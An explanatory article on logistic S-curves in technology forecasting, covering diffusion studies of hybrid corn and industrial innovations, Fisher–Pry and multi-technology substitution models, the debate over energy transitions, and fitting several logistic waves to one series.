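# Logistic curves in technology forecasting, and why one series can show several waves of growth

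## The logistic curve and its use in forecasting technology

A logistic curve is a symmetric S-shaped curve that describes growth towards a fixed limit. Growth is almost exponential at first, reaches its greatest absolute speed halfway to the limit, and then slows until the series levels off. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the curve in the 1830s to describe human populations. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists and engineers have also fitted it to the spread of new technologies, from hybrid seed to mobile telephones. The curve appeals to forecasters because three numbers define it. Anyone who can estimate them from the early part of a series can calculate the rest, including the level at which growth will stop.

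Many long series flatten, sometimes for years, and then climb towards a second plateau. Forecasters have fitted two or more logistic curves to a single series of this kind, but they disagree about what the extra curves represent.

### The equation and its parameters

Let N be the quantity that grows, for instance the number of households with a telephone. If N always grew in proportion to itself, its equation would be dN/dt = rN, and growth would be exponential without end. The logistic equation adds a brake:

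dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens, which many papers call the carrying capacity or saturation level. The growth rate r is the rate of exponential growth at the start, when N is so small that the bracket is close to 1. The bracket is one half when N is half the ceiling, and zero when N reaches it. Dividing both sides by N shows that the proportional growth rate, r(1 − N/K), falls in a straight line as N rises. The statistician Udny Yule called this the fundamental property of the logistic in a 1925 address, part of which Shulman (1997) reprints in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*.

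To solve the equation, put everything containing N on one side. The expression dN/[N(1 − N/K)] splits into dN/N + dN/(K − N), and integrating gives

ln[N/(K − N)] = r(t − tₘ)

where tₘ is the constant of integration. Rearranged for N, this becomes

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − tₘ)))

At t = tₘ the exponential equals 1 and N equals K/2, half its ceiling. This date is the curve's midpoint, when N grows fastest in absolute terms, at rK/4 a year.

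The logarithmic form also shows how long the rise takes. The ratio N/(K − N) is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so its logarithm increases by ln 81, about 4.39. Because the logarithm increases by r every year, the time from 10% to 90%, known as the characteristic time, is ln(81)/r.

Suppose a technology spreads with a growth rate r of 0.44 a year and a midpoint in 2010. Its characteristic time is 4.39/0.44, or about ten years, so it reaches 10% of its ceiling in 2005 and 90% in 2015.

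| Year | Level, % of ceiling | Proportional growth, % a year | Absolute growth, points of the ceiling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.2 | 43 | 0.5 |
| 2005 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 2010 | 50 | 22 | 11 |
| 2015 | 90 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Between 2000 and 2005 the level rises eightfold, while proportional growth falls only from 43% to 40%. With ordinary noise in the data, an observer in 2005 could hardly tell this series from an exponential one and would have very little evidence for estimating the ceiling.

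The 10% and 90% marks are a convention. Levinson (2026), in *The 'b's' Knees*, notes that work on technology diffusion commonly summarizes a curve by its midpoint and 10–90% time, while other fields use geometric rules to date the start and end of rapid growth. One rule extends the tangent at the midpoint to the floor and the ceiling, which gives a window from about 12% to 88%. Another uses the third derivative and gives 21% to 79%. In the example above, where the characteristic time is ten years, these rules give durations of roughly nine and six years. Two studies can therefore appear to disagree about the speed of a technology when they have only measured different stretches of the same curve.

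### From populations to corn and steel

Verhulst took up the problem at the request of his teacher, the astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who knew that exponential growth, if projected far enough, leads to impossible populations. Verhulst argued that a population grows in geometric progression until good land becomes hard to find, after which the growth rate declines. He admitted that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about how it declines, and he chose the simplest, a decline in proportion to the growth of the population. He named the result "logistic" in 1845. His work was then neglected, and in 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University independently arrived at the same equation while fitting the American census. Their forecast later proved too low. Pearl and Reed likened population growth to a chemical reaction whose own product speeds it up while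 the raw material runs out. They also warned, in a passage that Shulman reprints, that fitting a curve to data cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind the change.

Economists soon borrowed the idea. In the interwar years Simon Kuznets and Arthur Burns documented how the growth of individual industries slows with age. Zvi Griliches, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, drew on Pearl and Kuznets to study a single technology, hybrid corn. This seed comes from controlled crosses between inbred lines and yielded some 15 to 20% more than ordinary varieties. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 31 American states and 132 smaller districts. Each curve summarised an area's annual figures in three numbers: an origin (the date at which the area reached 10% of its ceiling), a slope (the growth rate r) and a ceiling.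 Iowa had its origin around 1936, a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%, giving a characteristic time of a little over four years. Georgia had its origin around 1948, a slope of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80%, giving a characteristic time of almost nine years.

Griliches found mostly economic reasons for the differences in these numbers. Seed companies entered first where they expected the largest profits, and farmers switched faster and more completely where switching was more profitable. Part of Georgia's delay came from a lack of suitable seed rather than farmers' reluctance, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s.

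Griliches treated the logistic curve as only a "summary device", somewhat more sophisticated than an average. He preferred it to the cumulative normal curve, which looks almost the same, because it was simpler to fit and interpret. He estimated each ceiling, K, by eye, adjusting it until the points fell roughly on a straight line on logistic graph paper, and he discarded observations below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling. The fits were very close, but he told readers to treat the reported correlations with caution, partly because they left out those extremes. Much later, he was "not entirely happy" with a formula in which adoption depends only on time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried an alternative in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability, and therefore on the seed's improving quality and falling price.

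Edwin Mansfield supplied more of a mechanism. In a 1961 paper, he modelled how rapidly a new technique spreads from one firm to another and tested the model on twelve innovations in four industries. The industries were bituminous coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads, and all but one of the innovations required investment in heavy equipment (Stokey, 2018). As Metcalfe (2005) explains in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, Mansfield assumed that the fraction of remaining firms adopting an innovation in the next interval depended on the proportion of firms already using it, its profitability and its capital cost. He approximated this relationship by a series expansion, dropped the terms of third and higher order, and obtained a logistic curve. He then used profitability and capital cost to explain why some innovations spread faster than others, and the two variables accounted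 for about nine tenths of the variation. On average it took five to ten years before half the firms in an industry had begun to use an important innovation.

Griliches cited a similar argument from the mathematician Alfred Lotka, in which growth is some function of the level already reached. If one keeps only the first two terms of that function's expansion, the solution is a logistic curve. Almost any process that speeds up as it grows and then slows as it nears a limit will look logistic at that level of approximation. This largely explains why the curve fits corn, locomotives and fruit flies, and it also means that a good fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

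### Shares, quantities and performance

Forecasters apply the curve to three kinds of series, though it is not equally well justified for all of them. The first is a share of a market, such as the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed. The second is an absolute quantity, such as a population, the number of telephones in a country, or tonnes of steel. The third is a measure of performance, such as the speed of an aircraft or the efficiency of an engine.

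The case for the logistic curve is strongest for shares, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Griliches reasoned that seed producers could expand supply exponentially but could sell no more seed than farmers had land to plant, so growth had to slow. In the equation, N corresponds to the adopters, whose experience persuades others, and K − N to the people left to persuade. Using shares also separates the spread of the technology from the growth of the whole market.

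The 100% limit justifies an S-shaped curve, but not specifically a logistic one. Metcalfe reports that many observed diffusion curves are lopsided and grow fastest before the halfway mark, and *The Diffusion of Innovations* (1982) warned that using the logistic routinely can seriously bias estimates of how fast a technology spreads. The ceiling may also be well below 100%. Griliches put it at 53% for hybrid corn in Louisiana. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he added that this final level is "not unique or constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it, although a constant ceiling fitted the data well in all but the most marginal areas. The curve also depends on which share is measured. Of 30 railroads in one of Mansfield's later studies, more than 70% took over eight years to complete the change to diesel locomotives once they had begun,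 so the percentage of railroads with at least one diesel was far higher than the percentage of traffic that diesels hauled.

An absolute quantity has no arithmetical limit, so its ceiling has to be estimated from the data along with the curve's other parameters. Verhulst's own attempts show how unstable the result can be. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, relates that Verhulst ran the curve through the Belgian population figures for 1815, 1830 and 1845 and obtained a ceiling of 6.6 million. Two years later he changed the braking term and got 9.5 million. A later author re-estimated the ceiling with newer figures and got 13.7 million. Belgium had 10.2 million inhabitants when Cramer wrote. An absolute quantity can also keep rising for reasons unrelated to diffusion. After every household has a telephone, the number of telephones still grows if the number of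 households does, or if people want a second one.

The reasoning behind the logistic equation is hardest to apply to performance, because an engine's efficiency has no adopters who persuade the rest. The usual defence is that returns diminish. Metcalfe finds this argument already in Kuznets and Burns, who held that a major invention opens the way to many improvements, that each tends to matter less than the last, and that progress slows unless somebody makes a radical breakthrough. Sometimes physics sets a ceiling, as with motors, which cannot deliver more energy than they take in. For other measures, such as the amount of computation a dollar buys, nobody knows of a limit close enough to be useful in a forecast, so the ceiling rests on a judgement about what remains to be discovered. In *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996) conceded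 that earlier researchers had found the logistic inadequate for total populations, and applied it instead to life expectancy, which is closer to a performance measure. They expected the rise to end at about 80 years for men and the mid-80s for women, partly because no breakthrough in longevity was in sight.

### When a series rises twice

Percentage growth along a logistic curve falls from the start, so a series whose percentage growth rises again cannot be following a single logistic curve. Yule drew this conclusion in 1925 and suggested two explanations for such a series. The population might be passing from a slow cycle of growth to a faster one, as when an agricultural country industrialises, or it might be a mixture of two populations, each with its own cycle.

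Griliches's figures show how easily a mixture can produce several waves, or S-shaped phases of growth. If Iowa and Georgia had planted equal areas of corn, his fitted curves imply that hybrids would have covered 45% of the combined area in 1940 and 50% in 1942. The share would have been just 52% in 1946, an apparent plateau, before rising to 68% in 1952 and 89% in 1960. The combined series has two waves, although neither state had more than one.

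A single process can also appear to have several waves of growth if its ceiling changes. Metcalfe points out that when the ceiling rises along a logistic curve, the result may look like one logistic on top of another, so one cannot deduce the underlying process from the shape alone. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying Capacity*, developed a model of this type and fitted it to the populations of several countries.

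When a series flattens and then rises again, several processes may be at work or only one, and the two explanations lead to quite different forecasts. If the waves belong to separate technologies or separate groups of buyers, the last plateau will hold until another technology or group comes along, and a forecaster can look for one. If growth itself raises the ceiling, a plateau may be only a pause, and the level at which the series last flattened is a poor guide to its final level.

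## How one technology's share replaces another's

A market is easiest to analyse when only two technologies compete to do the same job. Each gains the share the other loses, so one technology's share describes the whole market. Forecasters call this "substitution". If the new technology takes over completely, its share has a ceiling of 100%, and only the growth rate and midpoint of its logistic curve are unknown.

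### The Fisher–Pry model

John Fisher and Robert Pry, of the General Electric research centre in Schenectady, New York, gave the idea its standard form in *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971). They assumed that many technical advances amount to a competition between two ways of meeting the same need, and that a newcomer that has won a few per cent of the market will go on to replace its rival completely. They also assumed that the proportional growth rate of the newcomer's share is proportional to the share the old product still holds.

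With f for the newcomer's share, the last assumption becomes (1/f)(df/dt) = r(1 − f), or

df/dt = rf(1 − f)

This is the logistic equation with K set to 1, so its logarithmic form is

ln[f/(1 − f)] = r(t − tₘ)

The ratio f/(1 − f), the newcomer's sales divided by the old product's, is called the Fisher–Pry transform. Plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, it follows a straight line with slope r and crosses 1 at the midpoint. Fisher and Pry used the term "takeover time" for the time the newcomer's share takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

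Two observations are enough to fix a straight line. Suppose a new kind of boiler had 4% of sales in 2010 and 12% in 2015. The transform is 0.04/0.96 in 2010 and 0.12/0.88 in 2015, with logarithms of −3.18 and −1.99. The logarithm rose by 1.19 in five years, so r is 0.237 a year. At that rate, the logarithm takes another 1.99/0.237, or 8.4, years to reach zero, so the new boiler should pass half the market in 2023 and reach 90% around the end of 2032. Its characteristic time is 4.39/0.237, or about 18.5 years.

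The dates look more precise than they are. If the true share in 2010 was 3%, the 90% date moves earlier, to 2029, and if it was 5%, the date moves later, to 2037. The transform stretches both ends of the scale, so the step from 1% to 2% is as long as the step from 50% to 67%. Small errors in early shares, which are usually the least accurate, therefore change the slope of the whole line. Forecasters reduce the problem by fitting the line to many years of data.

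Fisher and Pry tried the model on 17 substitutions. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reproduces their list:

| New product for old | Takeover time, years | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Synthetic for natural fibres | 58 | 1969 |
| Plastic for leather | 57 | 1957 |
| Margarine for butter | 56 | 1957 |
| Electric-arc for open-hearth furnaces (specialty steels) | 47 | 1947 |
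| Water-based for oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Sulphate for tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 |
| Titanium dioxide for lead and zinc oxide pigments | 26 | 1949 |
| Plastic for hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 |
| Plastic for other hulls in pleasure boats | 20 | 1966 |
| Organic for inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 |
| Synthetic for natural tyre fibres | 17.5 | 1948 |
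| Plastic for metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
| Basic-oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |
| Detergent for soap (United States) | 8.75 | 1951 |
| Detergent for soap (Japan) | 8.25 | 1962 |

Substitution speeds differ sevenfold, but the shape of the curve hardly changes. Steelmakers took 42 years to switch from Bessemer converters to open-hearth furnaces, but only about a decade to switch from open-hearth to basic-oxygen furnaces, so a forecaster can't infer the slope from the industry alone. When Fisher and Pry measured time from each midpoint in units of the takeover time, all 17 series fell close to one curve. The main exception was synthetic rubber, which ran ahead of its fitted line because of the Second World War.

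That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Each substitution had its own midpoint and takeover time, so the plot tests only whether the remaining shape is roughly logistic. The midpoint for plastic in cars was ten years away when the paper appeared, so that row is largely a forecast. In every row, the new technology was also winning. Peterka mentions the airship, which lost to the aeroplane, but the list includes no such cases. It therefore cannot show how often a technology reaches a few per cent and goes no further, which the model assumes never happens.

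### Several competitors at once

Energy markets rarely have only two competitors. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975), Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, proposed treating wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. Two logistic shares add up to 100% if one is the mirror image of the other, but three or more independent logistic curves generally do not. For example, if oil and gas both climbed towards 100%, their combined share would eventually exceed the whole market.

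In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979), Marchetti and Nakicenovic solved this by arranging the technologies in order of appearance and letting one at a time depart from its logistic curve.

1. **Fit the logistic phases.** For each technology that is clearly growing or clearly declining, fit a straight line to ln[f/(1 − f)].
2. **Compute the remainder.** Find the oldest technology whose share is still rising. Set its share equal to 100% minus the shares of all the others. This is its saturation phase.
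3. **Find the start of its decline.** Follow y = ln[f/(1 − f)] for this technology. The line bends over, peaks, turns down and gradually straightens. Saturation ends when the ratio of its curvature to its slope, y″/y′, reaches its minimum, which is when the falling line is closest to straight.
4. **Let it decline.** Take the level and slope of y at that moment and extend them as a straight line, which gives a falling logistic curve. The next oldest technology now becomes the remainder, and the procedure returns to step 2.

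For example, suppose technology A's share declines logistically at a rate of 0.08 a year from 50% in year 0, and technology C's share grows logistically at the same rate with its midpoint in year 40. Technology B's share is the remainder.

| Year | A, % | B (remainder), % | C, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| 10 | 31 | 61 | 8 |
| 20 | 17 | 66 | 17 |
| 30 | 8 | 61 | 31 |
| 40 | 4 | 46 | 50 |

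B peaks at two thirds of the market because C begins to take share faster than A gives it up, which requires no assumption about B itself. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found a similar pattern in the world energy data, where no source filled the market and the leading one peaked at 60 to 70%. If no other technology entered, B's transformed line would keep straightening indefinitely. A fourth technology would eventually bend it again, and the date given by the curvature rule falls before that happens.

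The steps have different kinds of justification. Logistic growth is a hypothesis about behaviour, which Marchetti and Nakicenovic took from Fisher and Pry. Computing one share as a remainder is bookkeeping that makes the total 100%. But choosing the oldest growing technology as the remainder is a substantive claim, as is the assumption that a new technology does not affect those already in decline. The curvature rule has no theoretical basis. Marchetti and Nakicenovic said they defined their constraints empirically from a few cases and adopted this rule because it suited a number of observed substitutions.

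They also applied the procedure to about 300 examples from 60 data sets, covering the world, individual countries and parts of the energy industry such as electric utilities, and found close fits throughout. In a harder test, published in an earlier IIASA report of the same title, Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) estimated the coefficients for world energy from the years 1900 to 1920 alone and compared the resulting curves with the following half century. The agreement was good, with an error of about 7% at the end of the period, when natural gas had strayed from its curve. This is evidence that trends in shares persisted through a depression and a world war. The test was not quite a forecast from 1920, however, because the analysts already knew which fuels had entered the market and had devised their rules by looking at such histories.

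In the world energy system, a new source took about 100 years to grow from a 1% share to a 50% share. That corresponds to a growth rate r of 0.046 a year and a characteristic time of about 96 years. In West Germany, the same increase took 20 to 30 years.

### Why shares should follow the curve

The regularity called for an explanation, and Peterka, a visitor at IIASA from the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, looked for one in investment. Peterka and Fleck (1978) reprinted his derivation in the theoretical volume of the IIASA report. Let Pᵢ be the output of technology i, cᵢ its cost per unit and p the market price. Let αᵢ be the capital needed to add one unit of annual output. If each established technology pays for its own expansion out of its own earnings, then

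αᵢ(dPᵢ/dt) = Pᵢ(p − cᵢ)

Divide by Pᵢ, write the equation once for the old technology and once for the new, and subtract. The price, which nobody can forecast, drops out. If both need the same capital α per unit, what remains is

d/dt ln(P₂/P₁) = (c₁ − c₂)/α

The ratio P₂/P₁ is the Fisher–Pry transform. Its logarithm therefore rises in a straight line as long as the cost difference and the capital requirement stay constant, and the slope r is the first divided by the second. A technology that saves $10 a year on each unit of output and needs $100 of capital for each unit of capacity has a growth rate r of 0.1 a year and a characteristic time of 44 years. Peterka allowed for differences in quality by subtracting from a product's cost any extra amount buyers would pay for better quality. He also showed that temporary swings in cost largely average out, which would explain why shares look much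 smoother than total output.

Peterka's equations for several competitors do not require any share to be calculated as the remainder. The logarithm of the ratio between any two shares follows a straight line over time, and the shares automatically add up to 100%. When he plotted wood, coal, oil and gas in pairs, the lines were roughly straight, and the ratio of gas to oil was nearly level. The one substantive difference from the Marchetti–Nakicenovic procedure is that, in Peterka's equations, a newcomer speeds up the fall of technologies already in decline. Peterka thought it unlikely that their decline could be wholly independent of competition among newer technologies, and he regarded Marchetti's rule as a good approximation to a more general law.

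In *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution* (1979), Bernard Spinrad, a nuclear engineer at Oregon State University, objected to the investment equation. In a capital-intensive industry, the price exceeds the operating cost of almost every technology in use, so the equation makes even an uneconomic technology grow exponentially. Adding the equations together also implies a price at which the whole industry exactly finances its own growth. Spinrad recognised this as the pricing principle of centrally planned economies. In market economies, however, capital flows into profitable industries and out of others.

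Spinrad kept the general structure but gave it a different justification. If one technology is the best investment, a purely rational investor should build nothing else, yet industries continue to build several. He suggested that a technology's expansion depends on its economic merit multiplied by the confidence people have in it, and that existing capacity is a measure of that confidence, since it is safe to build what others have built before. Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, compared several definitions of merit. The one he preferred is the reciprocal of dᵢ, the price a technology would have to charge once investors had received their normal return. If the industry as a whole grows at rate ρ, each share then follows

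dfᵢ/dt = ρfᵢ[(1/dᵢ)/Σⱼ(fⱼ/dⱼ) − 1]

A technology gains share if its merit is above the market average and loses share if it is below. The equation also implies that shares stay fixed in an industry that has stopped growing. Spinrad corrected this by counting the replacement of worn-out plant as new construction.

Spinrad compared the theories numerically using three invented electricity technologies, loosely resembling fossil, nuclear and solar power. The nuclear-like one cost $155 per kilowatt-year before additional capital charges, against $174 for the fossil-like one, but needed more capital. Under Peterka's model, in an industry growing at 7.5% a year, the two figures rose to $321 and $292, and the nuclear-like technology lost share. Under a rule based on cost alone, it spread very rapidly. Under Spinrad's preferred rule, it spread slowly if investors wanted a small excess return and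 declined slowly if they wanted a large one. He acknowledged that such synthetic cases did not test the theories against reality, but they show that different theories of investment can produce curves of the same general form and still predict different winners.

Metcalfe offers a more general argument. Let each technology's output grow at its own rate gᵢ, and let ḡ be the average of these rates, weighted by market share. A share is one technology's output divided by the total, so its proportional growth rate is the difference between the two growth rates:

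dfᵢ/dt = fᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

Biologists and economists know this equation as replicator dynamics. A share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average, just as a gene spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than the population as a whole. With only two technologies, the newcomer's share is f and the average is ḡ = fg₂ + (1 − f)g₁. The newcomer's advantage is therefore

g₂ − ḡ = (1 − f)(g₂ − g₁)

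and substituting this into the replicator equation gives

df/dt = (g₂ − g₁)f(1 − f)

This is the Fisher–Pry equation, in which the growth rate r is the new technology's growth rate minus the old one's. The new technology's share grows at a slower percentage rate as it rises, because the technology makes up more of the market average it competes against.

So far this is algebra, and it holds for any two outputs. The hypothesis is that g₂ − g₁ stays constant for decades. Metcalfe distinguishes a "logistic law", which always applies to shares, from the logistic curve, which appears over time only if there are two technologies and their growth rates are constant. With three or more technologies, a share can rise and then fall without any special rule. Oil, for example, gains share while it grows faster than the average, and loses share once faster-growing rivals have raised the average above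 oil's growth rate.

Some current models use the replicator equation but drop the constant difference. In *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science*, Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2017) model car technologies by having consumers compare vehicles in pairs, with comparisons becoming more frequent as a technology's market share rises. They argue that share matters because people learn about cars by seeing others drive them, and because a small industry cannot expand its factories quickly. Taxes, subsidies and the spread of vehicle prices alter the rates of substitution in their model, whereas Fisher and Pry used a single fixed slope.

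### What the model leaves out

Neither the Fisher–Pry model nor its extensions can forecast the emergence of a new technology, as Peterka states. An analyst who wants to include a new energy source has to choose its starting date and slope. Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed that nuclear power would supply 6% of the world's energy in 2000. For a combined "solar or fusion" source, their 1978 scenario assumed a start in 2000 and the same growth rate as nuclear power. The inability to forecast new technologies matters less in a slow system, where a newcomer needs decades to become important, than in markets where new product generations appear every few years.

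The beginning of the curve is also unreliable. No technology can finance itself before it has any sales, so outside money pays for its first growth. Marchetti and Nakicenovic observed that this usually makes the share grow rapidly until it reaches 2 or 3% of the market, where the curve bends and growth slows. Natural gas sometimes kept up its early pace as far as 10%, perhaps because it could use existing pipes. A forecaster who draws the line through shares below the bend will predict the takeover too early, and cannot tell from those shares whether the bend is still to come.

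A straight line also requires a constant relative advantage. New technologies usually become cheaper as producers gain experience, which would steepen the line, but old ones may improve too. Metcalfe mentions the "sailing ship effect", the tendency of an established technology to improve when a rival threatens it. Peterka defended the assumption of a constant advantage by arguing that experience lowers both operating costs and the capital needed for new capacity, so their ratio might remain stable. That is plausible for an established technology, but it has to be checked against the data in each case. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of the field, lists alternatives to the plain curve, including a "flexible logistic" that Bewley and Fiebig designed in 1988.

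Finally, some buyers keep both products. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) includes people who use both the old and the new technology, as well as those who use only one. Its simulations end with the new technology taking over, the two coexisting lastingly, or the old one resisting replacement, sometimes only for a while. The outcome depends on how costly it is to adopt the new technology or keep the old one, and on which one dual users prefer. Because the simulations use chosen parameter values, they do not show how common each outcome is, but they do undermine the assumption that a technology with a few per cent of the market is certain to take the rest.

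### Falling shares and rising amounts

A share curve does not show the size of the market. Suppose the old technology's output grows by 1% a year and the new one's by 6%. The difference is 0.05, so the new technology goes from 10% to 90% of the market in 88 years. During that time the old technology's share falls from 90% to 10%, but its output grows to 2.4 times its starting level. Now suppose the old technology's output shrinks by 3% a year and the new one's grows by 2%. The difference is again 0.05 and the share curve is identical, but the old technology's output falls by 93%.

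The historian of science Jean-Baptiste Fressoz has made this ambiguity central to a wider attack on the idea of energy transitions. In *More and More and More* (2024), he argues that energy sources have mostly accumulated and that the usual sequence from wood to coal to oil is misleading. Bickhardt (2025), in a review of the book titled *The Accumulation of Energies*, writes that Fressoz gives Marchetti a leading part in this story. Earlier analysts had stacked absolute quantities in their graphs, but Marchetti plotted relative shares, so his graphs showed a history of substitution.

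In the CNRS News interview *The myth of energy transition* (2025), Fressoz said that world firewood production has doubled since 1960, from one to two billion cubic metres a year, and that China alone burns as much coal as the entire world did in 1980. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had expected a relatively rapid phase-out of coal. The effect on the climate depends on these absolute amounts, as Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) also says, because a tonne of coal does no less damage when it is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

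Defenders of shares reply that they show how people obtain their energy better than tonnage alone does. The Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?* accepts that the world uses as much coal and biomass as ever, but notes that the population is about eight times larger than at the start of the industrial revolution. Biomass supplied nearly all energy in 1800 and just over half in 1900, while traditional biomass supplies about 5% today. Absolute use sometimes falls too. Renew Extra Weekly's *what transition* (2025) cites Britain, which has closed its last coal-fired power station.

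Modellers can add that they never meant a share to stand for a quantity. Peterka divided the forecast into two parts, the evolution of shares and the growth of total production, and multiplying them gives the absolute amount. This also shows when substitution will begin to reduce the old technology's output. In the Fisher–Pry model the old share, 1 − f, shrinks at a proportional rate of rf. If the total market grows at rate G, the old technology's output grows at G − rf, so it peaks when

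f = G/r

With the world energy system's r of 0.046 and a market growing by 2% a year, use of an old fuel competing with a single new one would keep growing until the new fuel had 43% of the market. If the market grew faster than 4.6% a year, use of the old fuel would never decline, however small its share became. Use of a fuel can therefore keep rising during a perfectly regular substitution, so forecasting emissions requires the market's growth rate, G, as well as r.

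This answers the complaint about percentages, but Fressoz also disputes that the fuels are rivals. He told CNRS News that British coal mines in the early twentieth century used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up their tunnels, while a century earlier the British had burned 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood. Similarly, oil mainly powers vehicles that take large quantities of coal to make. When a new technology increases demand for the old one, multiplying a share by a separately forecast total can go wrong, because the total for wood depends on how much coal people dig. Fressoz accepts that wood had become a negligible part of the energy mix in industrial countries by 1900, and that diesel engines replaced steam engines in the 1920s and 1930s. Fuel statistics count firewood but not pit props, so wood can lose the market for heat while foresters cut more of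 it than before.

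## Fitting several waves of growth to one series

When an absolute quantity flattens and then starts to grow again, forecasters usually describe it as a sum of logistic curves. *Bi-logistic growth* (Meyer, 1994) uses two curves for systems with two phases of logistic growth, which may overlap or follow one another. Perrin Meyer, Jason Yung and Jesse Ausubel later extended the method to any number of waves and named it loglet analysis, from "logistic" and "wavelet". In 1999 they published a primer on the mathematics of their software, Loglet Lab.

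### A sum of logistic curves

The bi-logistic model is

N(t) = K₁/(1 + e^(−r₁(t − t₁))) + K₂/(1 + e^(−r₂(t − t₂)))

Each curve has its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, so a two-wave model has six parameters, and every further wave adds three. The later wave's ceiling, K₂, is the amount that wave contributes, so the series levels off at K₁ + K₂. Many fits also place a constant base under the waves, which adds one more parameter.

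Marchetti and colleagues applied the model to the population of England from 1541 to 1975. The earlier wave has a ceiling of 5 million, a midpoint in 1540 and a characteristic time of 132 years. The later one has a ceiling of 48 million, a midpoint in 1892 and a characteristic time of 166 years. They attributed the 5 million to the limits of medieval technology, and treated the industrial revolution as one very large innovation that made room for 48 million more. These parameters give the following populations, in millions:

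| Year | Medieval wave | Industrial wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| 1650 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 1700 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 1750 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| 1800 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| 1850 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 16.9 |
| 1900 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| 1950 | 5.0 | 39.5 | 44.5 |

The industrial wave has no start date, because a logistic curve never reaches zero. In 1750 it is at only 2% of its ceiling but already accounts for 18% of the population. The two waves do not affect each other in the equation, which would be the same for two separate populations growing side by side.

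There is less evidence for the medieval wave than for the industrial one. The data begin a year after its midpoint, so they include none of its lower half, and the curve implies that England had only half a million people in 1474, which is far too few. Japan is a clearer case. On a base of 5 million people, Marchetti and colleagues fitted a wave of 28 million with a midpoint in 1537 and another of 103 million with a midpoint in 1950. Japan was largely closed to Western technology until the 1860s and then adopted it eagerly, which gives an independent date to compare with the later wave. That wave had reached about 2% of its ceiling in 1868.

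In England the waves are sequential, since the medieval one had passed 99% of its ceiling before the industrial one reached 1%. Other arrangements leave no visible plateau. When a new wave starts while the old one is growing fastest, the two are superposed, and growth in the total may slow for a while without stopping. Waves converge when a fast one starts after a slow one and both finish together, which looks like a single lopsided curve. They diverge when they start together and one finishes much sooner, so a steep rise is followed by a long, slow one.

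The yearly growth of a logistic curve forms a bell-shaped hump over time. For two waves of equal size and speed, the humps merge into one if their peaks are less than 2 ln(2 + √3)/r apart, or 0.6 of the characteristic time. For example, if each wave takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% and their midpoints are five years apart, the plot shows a single burst of growth, and an analyst would see no reason to fit two curves.

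### From a plot to a set of parameters

Analysts first decide how many waves to fit, because every later step depends on that number. A renewed rise in percentage growth rules out a single logistic curve but doesn't show how many waves there are. To estimate the number, they plot yearly growth, smooth the plot to reduce humps caused by noise, and count the humps that remain. The amount of smoothing affects how many waves they find.

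The choice of waves can remain arbitrary even when the fit is good. Marchetti and colleagues fitted four waves to the population of the United States, centred on periods of rapid economic expansion, but admitted that "equally good alternative fits exist". Several waves can also imitate another kind of curve. *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function* (2024) reproduced a single, lopsided Gompertz curve almost perfectly with three logistic curves.

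Each wave then needs starting values. The midpoint is the year in which the hump peaks, and the ceiling is the rise in the series across the hump. The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm early in the wave, before the ceiling slows growth much.

A computer improves these guesses by nonlinear least squares. It calculates each year's residual, which is the observed value minus the sum of the curves, and adjusts the parameters to minimize the sum of the squared residuals. No formula gives the best parameters directly, as one does for a straight line, so the program changes them little by little until no small change improves the fit. A very different set of values may still fit better, such as one where a single long wave replaces two short ones, so careful analysts repeat the search from several starting points.

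Analysts also have to choose whether to fit the original values or their logarithms. Squared residuals in the original units give most weight to the largest values, so in a series that grows a millionfold, the early decades barely affect the fit. With logarithms, a 10% error matters as much at the beginning as at the end.

The residuals of a good fit scatter around zero without any pattern. If the data stay above the curve for several years in a row and then below it for several more, the model is inadequate. It may be missing a wave, or its curves may have the wrong shape.

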